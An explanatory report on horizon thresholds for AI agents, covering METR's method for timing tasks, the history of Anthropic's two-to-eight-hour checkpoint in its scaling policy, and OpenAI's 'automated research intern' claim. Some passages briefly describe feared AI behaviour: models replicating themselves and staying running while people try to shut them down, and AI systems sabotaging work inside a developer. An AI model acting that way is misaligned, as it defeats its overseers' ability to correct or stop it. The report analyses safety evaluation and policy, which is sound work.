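# Work-day, work-week and work-month thresholds for AI agents

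## What a horizon threshold is and how working time is counted

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. For example, it may write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Developers, evaluators and forecasters often describe an agent's capability by how long the tasks it can do would take a person, such as an hour, a day or a month. Some of them use one length as a marker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a checkpoint at tasks of two to eight hours. OpenAI, a competitor, defined an "automated research intern" by tasks of a few days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made forecasts for a month of 167 working hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a year or more as its marker for the full automation of coding.

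An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%. A horizon threshold is a value of the time horizon chosen to mark when an agent reaches a new level or when its developer takes on a new duty. Work-day, work-week and work-month thresholds are all horizon thresholds.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

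The standard way of measuring the horizon comes from the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rule from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

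Skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The contractors who did the longer tasks earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. Each task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n durations).

That last step involves several judgement calls, which David Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Timing a random person would be useless, he said, because random people don't do this kind of work. METR leaves out failed attempts because people fail for reasons that have little to do with the task: METR misjudged their expertise, they got bored, or the pay scheme made it sensible to give up early. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person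 from dominating the result. An ordinary average would have raised the baseline times by about 25%, according to a January 2026 METR note by one of the paper's main authors. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues expect that leaving out the failures makes their times for those tasks too short.

The researchers estimated the baseline time for 21 tasks instead of measuring it, and fixed it at eight hours for seven research-engineering tasks. In those seven, people had eight hours to score as high as they could, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours. So some of the "eight-hour tasks" in the data have that length because eight hours was the limit, not because the work required it.

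Next the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

- p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at the task.
- t is the task's baseline time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which the fit has to find.
- β is the steepness of the curve, or how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The fit finds one value for each agent.
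- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, log h and log t cancel, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio between h and t matters, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from 20 hours to 40.

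The 80% horizon is calculated from the same curve. With natural logarithms, σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h · e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At a factor of five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours. That agent has reached the work-week threshold at 50% success but only the work-day threshold at 80%, so a threshold that gives only a duration is ambiguous without a success rate.

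The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, and according to METR's January note, improvement on the hardest tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's suite does not include such a set.

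The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who gives such an agent a two-hour task can't tell from the horizon whether it is one the agent always completes or one it never does.

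### Whose hours they are

The horizon measures the length of a task in human working time, though it is most often misread as how long the agent can keep working. The January note from METR describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, where "serial" means that the work is one connected stretch rather than a collection of separate jobs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task in a few hours, while one that has run for eight hours may have done a great deal of human work or none.

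The human in the comparison is what this report calls a low-context worker, someone who is skilled but new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee knows which bugs have come up before, where things are in the code and what the organisation cares about, and little of that is in the task description.

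How much this matters is hard to measure, but Kwa and colleagues ran a small test using five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. They compared how long the problems took the repository's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, a program that crashed because a folder did not exist, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would suggest, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest.

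If that ratio is accurate, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take an insider between 27 and 96 minutes. But I would not apply the ratio to longer work.

The contractors finished each job that had recorded times for both sides in under two hours, whereas a newcomer working for a month has the chance to learn the project.

### Eight, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours

The usual units are a work-day of 8 hours, a work-week of 40, a work-month of about 167 and a work-year of 2,000. The work-year is 50 weeks of 40 hours, with two weeks off, and the work-month is a twelfth of that. Kwa and colleagues use the same work-year when they divide a Google engineer's salary by 2,000 to get an hourly cost. Counting a month as 21 days of 8 hours instead gives 168 hours, and dividing 52 weeks of 40 hours by 12 gives 173.

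A calendar month has about 730 hours, compared with 167 in a work-month. A calendar week has 168, so "167 hours" is easy to mistake for an agent running non-stop for a week.

The eight-hour day and the 40-hour week come out of labour politics. The first treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. The *Hours of Work Commerce and Offices Convention 1930* extended these limits to shops and offices. The ILO's *Forty-Hour Week Convention, 1935* adopted the principle of a 40-hour week, partly so that workers would share in the benefits of rapid technical progress, but it came into force only in 1957. The UK Parliament's record of the *Convention concerning the Reduction of Hours of Work to Forty a Week* lists sixteen parties, not including the United States, so the 40-hour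 week must have spread largely by other routes.

These treaties limit how long an employer may keep people at work and don't address how long a task takes. The 1930 convention counts all the time a worker is at the employer's disposal, including meetings, messages and waiting for other people. METR counts only the time spent on a single task, so eight hours by its measure could easily fill two days at an office.

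Actual working hours also differ from the 2,000-hour convention. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) reproduces OECD figures. In 2024 the average ranged from 1,331 hours in Germany to 2,193 in Mexico, with the United States at 1,796. The table below divides some of these averages by 12 to get the length of a working month. Its last column shows how much earlier or later an agent's horizon would reach that length than it would reach 167 hours, if horizons doubled every 207 days, the long-run rate in Kwa and colleagues.

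| What counts as a month | Hours | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours a year ÷ 12 | 167 | none |
| 21 days of 8 hours | 168 | 2 days later |
| 40 hours × 52 weeks ÷ 12 | 173 | 12 days later |
| Average worker, Mexico | 183 | 28 days later |
| Average worker, South Korea | 155 | 21 days earlier |
| Average worker, United States | 150 | 32 days earlier |
| Average worker, Japan | 135 | 63 days earlier |
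| Average worker, United Kingdom | 126 | 84 days earlier |
| Average worker, Germany | 111 | 122 days earlier |
| Calendar month | 730 | 441 days later |

The country rows are only a rough guide. The measure, defined in OECD's *Hours worked*, includes part-time workers and excludes holidays and sick leave, so a country with many part-timers has a low monthly figure even if its full-time staff work long hours. The OECD also warns against comparing levels between countries because their sources and methods differ.

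Even so, the choice of working-month length has little effect on the predicted date. The shifts in that date shrink by roughly two fifths if horizons double about every four months, the faster rate that Rein thought a better guide in the AXRP interview. They are also small compared with the uncertainty in a single horizon, which covered more than a factor of ten for one model from late 2025. Confusing working time with calendar time matters more, because it moves the date by more than a year at the slower rate.

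### Why put a cut-off at one duration

People who propose a threshold can have quite different reasons for the number, and what would count against the number depends on the reason.

One reason to use a round unit of working time as a threshold is that it is easy to understand. Most people know roughly what a colleague gets done in a week, but few know what a benchmark score of 0.62 means. Rein said of the horizon that "we want it to be very intuitive", and a work-week or work-month is more intuitive than 130 hours. If this is the only reason, it doesn't matter that nothing special happens at 40 hours, but it does matter if readers misread the figure as, for example, the agent's running time or the output of an experienced employee.

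Another reason for a threshold is that some decisions require a specific number. A developer that promises extra tests or stronger safeguards for more capable models has to say how capable, just as a speed limit has to be set at some speed even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. The useful questions about such a threshold are whether anyone can tell when an agent has reached it and whether it comes early enough to leave time to act. Telling when an agent has reached it is already a problem for longer thresholds, because METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A work-day at 50% success is below that limit, but a work-week, a work-month and a work-year are all above it.

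The most ambitious reason is that something changes in kind at that duration, so that an agent just past it can do things, or replace people, in a way that an agent just short of it cannot. METR partly argues this way for 167 hours, citing the time a new employee needs to become useful. Evidence could show that no such change happens at that duration.

The horizon formula can't by itself show a break at one work-month, because the curve is smooth by construction. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows from 160 hours to 170, and its 80% horizon stays one-fifth as long. Its predicted success rate on a 167-hour task rises from about 49% to about 50%. Evidence for a break would have to come from raw success rates that depart from the curve, or from the way people divide up work and hand it over.

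## The work-day: Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless matching safeguards are in place. Anthropic therefore needed a way to tell when a model was capable enough to need stronger safeguards. For models that act on their own, it chose tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It wrote a task length into the policy in September 2023, a year and a half before Kwa and colleagues published their method for measuring horizons.

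### A test for self-replication

In 2023, Anthropic was concerned about autonomous replication, in which a model gets money, finds its way around computer systems and keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. With advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR, Anthropic planned to test models on simpler tasks they would have to manage first. Each task had to take a competent but not world-class expert roughly two to eight hours. A model that succeeded at 50% of the tasks would need the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one step above those Anthropic then used. An appendix listed five placeholder tasks.

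The two-to-eight-hour range therefore began as a rough guide to how hard the replication tests should be. Anthropic gave no argument for two hours or for eight. The closest it came was in the changelog for version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), where it said it had wanted "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats".

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it used a suite of five tasks with a pass mark of 50%, and it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. That makes the pass mark much easier to reach than METR's 50%. If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

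1 − (1 − p)^10

This equals one half when p is only 6.7%. A model with that value of p on each of the five tasks would have even odds of solving three or more, which is enough to pass.

The horizon formula shows how large the difference is. If an agent's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, it succeeds 6.7% of the time on tasks about 21 times as long as its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of just over 20 minutes would therefore have an even chance of passing a test made up of eight-hour tasks. In practice it would need a longer horizon, because the calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail all ten.

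An easy pass mark is reasonable for a warning, which should go off early. Critics objected because the 2023 policy had made 50% success on tasks of this kind the point at which a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, not a warning. In its test report, Anthropic treated 50% as a "yellow line", its term for a score past which it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the real line. If the five tasks were fair examples of two-to-eight-hour work, Anthropic had turned a trigger for safeguards into a warning. If they were easier, it should have said so. Claude 3 Opus did not cross the line, so the dispute had no practical effect at the time.

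In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. It thought the new tasks were a better test of two-to-eight-hour work. It also acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several answers.

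### From trigger to checkpoint

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and changed the role of the two-to-eight-hour range. Anthropic had come to think that replication abilities at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It added a threshold for AI research and development that a model could cross in two ways, one of which was to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

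The other was to speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic defined through effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold was two years' worth of that growth in a single year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

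Neither ability is easy to test for, so Anthropic used a simpler check. If a model could not yet do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own, Anthropic would conclude that it had not reached the research threshold. Replacing a junior researcher requires being able to do a day's programming, but a model that can do that may still be far from replacing one.

The checkpoint only has to come safely before the threshold, so nothing special needs to happen at eight hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against criminals and other non-state attackers stealing the model. It also promised to report on its progress, specify the safeguards for the research threshold and start testing for that threshold.

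Some critics saw the change as a retreat, because a capability that once triggered safeguards now only prompted more tests and preparation, and the new trigger was a far more dangerous capability. One suggested in 2025 that Anthropic should have kept the trigger at two to eight hours, to get practice applying the policy before it had models that could replace its researchers. I find this persuasive as an argument about timing. A company that has never had to respond to an autonomy threshold may not respond well to its first, especially if that threshold is the automation of its own research.

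It is less clear that ASL-3 security was the right response to practise. Anthropic explains in the changelog for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the dangers at the junior-researcher level generally don't depend on anyone stealing the model. They come from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which security against theft does little to prevent.

### How the checkpoint was used up

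Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 was the dramatic acceleration. A model at AI R&D-4 would need ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from models pursuing unintended goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced those risks. Version 2.1 kept the checkpoint, and version 2.2 did not change the checkpoint's wording.

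Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The checkpoint was meant to prepare for the ASL-3 security standard, but Anthropic adopted that standard for a reason unrelated to task length.

By February 2026 the checkpoint was no longer a useful shortcut. Anthropic announced that month that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also described this growing difficulty in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, its reports on the models' tests and risks. If Opus 4.6 had clearly fallen short of the checkpoint, the policy would have let Anthropic stop there, without subjective assessments.

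Anthropic responded by publishing a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk alongside the February announcement. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The reporting was much like what the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, though Anthropic maintained that no model had reached it.

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without the checkpoint.

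| Version | In effect from | Role of two-to-eight-hour tasks | Threshold for automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Trigger for ASL-3 at 50% success | None |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Checkpoint | Replace an entry-level researcher, or about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Checkpoint | The same two abilities, as separate levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Checkpoint | As in 2.1 |
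| 3.0 | February 2026 | None | Fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | None | Replace all research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | None | No change announced |

Anthropic spelled out the new threshold in version 3.1. A model would meet it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold would also be met if AI progress ran at double its expected pace, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. If a normal year brought a 9-fold gain, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic warned that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

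A threshold like this is closer to what people worry about than the length of a programming task, but it is much harder to check. An outside group can give an agent an eight-hour task and see whether it succeeds. But someone trying to find out whether AI progress has doubled, and whether AI caused it, has to estimate what progress would have been without AI, mostly from information that only the developer has. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and as relying on flexibility and trust.

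Anthropic seems aware of the gap, since it wrote in both versions 3.0 and 3.1 that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was both earlier and easier to measure. It needed a successor at a longer duration or a higher success rate, but neither version included one.

The research threshold has kept changing. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of the policy in July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. In November, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock-market listing. If that part is the research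 threshold, Anthropic went from ruling it out to activating it in about nine months.

### Eight-hour research tasks in 2024

A month after version 2.0 took effect, METR published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program for a graphics processor run faster. Kwa and colleagues later assigned each task a fixed length of eight hours, the top of Anthropic's range.

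The tasks have no single right answer. Each starts from a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and METR's own strong solution scores 1. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts scored above 0 in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%.

The researchers then compared people with agents built on the best models of the time, giving each side the same total hours per task.

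| Total hours per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Best agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 | People narrowly ahead |
| 32 | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

The hours in this comparison are running time for the agents and working time for the people, whereas a horizon counts only human working time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents in 2024 could do research tasks of a few hours while people were better at tasks of a day or more. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they could try many in two hours. A person may spend much of the first two hours understanding the problem.

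Each expert had eight hours, so the 32-hour result is the best of four separate attempts. It shows that people's scores varied enough for the best of four to be very good. It doesn't measure what one person would achieve with four days on the same problem, which is what a work-week threshold would need.

Time horizons in that period were much shorter than the RE-Bench comparison might suggest. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. That figure is based on single runs, and most of the tasks used to estimate it were different in kind from RE-Bench's. How close agents seemed to a work-day depended heavily on whether they could keep the best of several tries.

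### When agents passed eight hours

METR's later measurements can help estimate when an agent reached Anthropic's checkpoint, but the date depends on how one reads the policy. Version 2 specifies no success rate, and the top of the checkpoint's range is four times the bottom. A horizon takes almost 14 months to grow from two hours to eight at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or eight months if it doubles every four months.

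| Reading of the checkpoint | When an agent first met it, on METR's figures |
|---|---|
| Two-hour tasks at 50% success | August 2025 |
| Eight-hour tasks at 50% success | February 2026 |
| Two-hour tasks at 80% success | By May 2026 |
| Eight-hour tasks at 80% success | Not by May 2026 |

The August 2025 entry is OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The February 2026 entry is Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and a wide margin of error. METR added it to its page on February 20, four days before the version of Anthropic's policy without the checkpoint took effect. The two dates are not strictly comparable, because METR moved to a larger set of tasks between the measurements. The longest 80% horizon as of May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes.

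The earliest and latest of these dates are at least nine months apart, which is a long time for a policy trigger to be ambiguous. The ambiguity mattered less while Anthropic used the checkpoint only to rule out the research threshold, because the company could cautiously assume the earliest date. It would matter a great deal if reaching the checkpoint itself required new safeguards.

An agent can also pass eight hours at 50% and still fail many day-long tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours, the fitted curve puts an agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks between 55% and 60%. An employer would not accept that rate from a contractor unless checking the work was cheap and a failed job did no harm.

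The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and people with good forecasting records, used the stricter threshold of 80% success on eight-hour tasks in a 2026 question. Growing from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. From May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubles every 207 days.

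An 80% horizon of eight hours will be harder to confirm than these dates suggest. If the 80% horizon stays four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, an agent that reaches this threshold will have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A work-day at 80% success therefore presents the same measurement problem as a work-week at 50%.

### Eight hours and jobs

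An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't automate all jobs, even though most people work eight-hour days. METR gives three reasons for this on its page of measurements.

The eight hours are the time a low-context worker would need, and an experienced employee may need far less for the same work. METR also tests mainly software and related work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the figure can't be applied to a day of accounting or nursing. Richard Ngo's "one-day AGI" is a much higher mark because it has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks that take a day.

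METR's remaining reason is that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. They come with full instructions and a program that scores the result. Most jobs involve other people, and often nobody can write down in advance what a good result would be. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

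These reasons don't apply equally to the job Anthropic was worried about. An entry-level researcher at an AI company works in software and machine learning, so the difference between fields matters little. The low-context objection is weak in the first week, when a new hire doesn't know the project either, but it gets stronger over the following months as they learn. Messiness applies from the start, because research involves deciding which experiments to run and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

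That is enough to explain how Opus 4.6 could pass eight hours in METR's tests while Anthropic maintained that it could not replace a junior researcher. It also suggests that a longer horizon on the same kind of task might not show that an agent can replace one, because an agent could go from eight hours to 40 on clean, well-specified programming tasks and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

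## A few days to a work-week: OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI uses tasks of a few days to mark progress towards automating its own research. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave target dates for two levels of AI system. Altman thought it plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Neither phrase specifies how long a task the system should be able to complete.

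In March 2026, Pachocki described an automated research intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) as a system to which people can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days".

Pachocki described the levels differently on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, about six months before the September deadline. He separated the intern from the researcher by how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, edited transcript by The Transcript Desk). An intern could carry out a request like "Run this evaluation differently", or try out someone's idea for improving a model. He did not expect any system in 2026 to manage "Go solve alignment", meaning the whole problem of making AI systems follow human intentions.

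A horizon measures how long a task takes a human, which can differ from how long the system runs. Pachocki used to spend a week coding experiments that AI now does in a weekend, The Decoder reported from the MIT Technology Review article. The human baseline is about 40 hours, and the AI's running time is at most about 60. If a faster model did the same experiments in an afternoon, the baseline would still be 40 hours, but the model would look less advanced if judged by running time alone.

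### Well-defined, directed, and a few days long

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, in its post *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met its intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the claim depends heavily on its three qualifiers.

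A research task is well-defined once someone has decided what to find out and what would count as an answer. Making those decisions is a large part of research, and OpenAI's agents do little of it. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small fraction.

This qualifier is harder to satisfy as tasks get longer. Pachocki said on the podcast that even if a year-long mathematics or coding problem is well specified, what to do on the first day is "a very open-ended problem". A few days may be near the limit of what a supervisor can spell out in advance, which would be a good reason to set the threshold there. OpenAI hasn't made this argument, though, and its data don't test it.

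"Under human direction" could mean that a researcher hands over the task and collects the result, which fits Pachocki's word "delegate". It could also mean that the researcher steers throughout, in which case an agent could complete three days of work in 20 short pieces, with someone correcting it after each one. The length of the whole task would then reflect the researcher's skill at dividing it up as much as the agent's ability.

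If "a few days" means two to five work-days, it covers 16 to 40 hours. A time horizon that doubles every four months takes about five months to grow from 16 hours to 40, while one that doubles every 207 days takes about nine months. OpenAI gives no success rate, and the word "including", read literally, would let a system qualify by completing a handful of such tasks.

The definition doesn't specify how well the skilled researcher knows the project either. If OpenAI means one of its own staff, a task that takes a few days is probably harder than a task of the same length in METR's tests, where the times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project.

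OpenAI gave no reason for choosing a few days, but the figure is close to what the trend in horizons would have suggested for the target date. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 24 hours, or three work-days, by late September 2026, after 3.4 doublings. If OpenAI reasoned this way, it chose the date first and derived the duration from the trend, so a few days may have no special significance.

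### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the time that all its researchers' agents spent running and dividing it into eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) puts the figure at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. One agent running for 24 hours would produce about that much, as would 25 agents running for an hour each. The single agent might be working on a task that takes several days and the 25 agents on separate short tasks, so the total doesn't show how long the tasks were.

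The figure also doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Six hours spent on an unproductive approach add as much to the total as six hours spent on a successful experiment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, which is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use.

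### Half of the work-day tasks needed help

OpenAI's other evidence comes closer to testing the intern. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and grouped them by the estimated time a human would need. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

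The four to eight hours are an estimate of how long the work would take a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Kahn reported the figure as the time the agents took, and Pachocki's two descriptions confuse the same two quantities.

The intervention figure covers only successful tasks, but it still puts a ceiling on what agents did alone. Let s be the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Fewer than half of the successes were unaided, so

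unaided success rate < s / 2

If agents succeeded at 80% of these tasks, they completed fewer than 40% without help. Even if they had succeeded at every task, they would have completed fewer than half without help. If longer tasks are harder, the agents' unaided 50% horizon on this work was therefore under eight hours, well short of a few days.

That ceiling may be somewhat too low. A researcher can step in because they changed their mind, or to save time on a task the agent would have finished anyway. The six months also include models older than those OpenAI was using in September. But the figure covers tasks of at most one work-day, and it is not evidence that agents can complete tasks of several days on their own.

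In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated much shorter horizons from OpenAI's charts. Agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% horizon for January to July at roughly 15 minutes, or 1/96 of three work-days, and July was much like the rest of the period.

After OpenAI updated its data in November, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimated about nine minutes for Google, which had published a similar chart. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

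The classifier may have estimated times for people who already knew OpenAI's systems, which could explain part of that gap. Naam estimates that such experts are up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, and real research requests are often messier than benchmark tasks.

OpenAI's claim could still be true, because its definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, whereas Naam requires agents to succeed 80% of the time without anyone stepping in. A manager would say that a human intern had done a three-day job even if the intern had asked one question along the way. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its agents do the equivalent. To show that, it would need to report their success rate on a set of tasks with baseline times of two to five days, and how much time researchers spent steering them.

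### Who decides that the intern has arrived

Gear Live's main objection was that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, with no way for outsiders to check. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, especially since OpenAI never named a pass mark. But Pachocki had said "a few days" in public half a year earlier, and had talked on the podcast about specific tasks and the need for supervision, so it is less fair to suggest that the company made up the definition afterwards.

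OpenAI also published evidence against its own case. It wrote that agents "still require significant human steering", called its measurements preliminary, and argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress. Naam could dispute the claim only because OpenAI had released success rates by task length. Grading the claim generously matters less here than it would have for Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, because OpenAI's announcement did not tie any new safeguard to the intern level.

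In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is a simpler test, with no set duration. A researcher choosing between the two would also weigh speed, price and round-the-clock availability, so a model could be preferred even if it couldn't do what a good human intern does over a summer, which is to learn a project and carry one piece of it through to the end.

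Gear Live suggested watching whether better models start arriving faster. That would be a good test of whether AI is speeding up research, but not of whether agents can do tasks that take a few days, because agents that do only shorter tasks could also speed up research. Clark (2026) observed in *Import AI 455* that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take only a few hours.

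Anthropic's experience suggests the same thing. In the company's breakdown of its own research, which Naam discussed in September, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Yet according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. That estimate is uncertain and rests partly on data that outsiders can't see, but if it is roughly right, AI became very useful to researchers well before it could do a multi-day task without them.

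### Forty hours as a threshold

A work-week is the upper end of OpenAI's "few days", and others have reached similar figures. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam cites this estimate as an example of how far benchmarks have moved from real work. According to Clark, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Steady growth from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to that level would have passed 40 hours in about August.

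Todd and Cotra estimated what agents can do, and neither treated 40 hours as the start of a new level. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of eight hours at 80% success is roughly equivalent to 40 hours at 50%, but it is stated as a work-day.

The case for a 40-hour threshold is weaker than the case for a shorter or longer one. A developer that wants an early warning is better off with an eight-hour threshold, which agents would reach sooner and which METR can still measure at 50% success. A week is also of little use for judging when an agent could replace an employee, because a new hire is still learning the job after five days. However, a week is a natural interval for managers to assign and review work, so the threshold could be useful for judging how closely people need to supervise agents. To test that, an evaluator would have to record how often people step in during the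 week, as well as whether the agent finishes the work.

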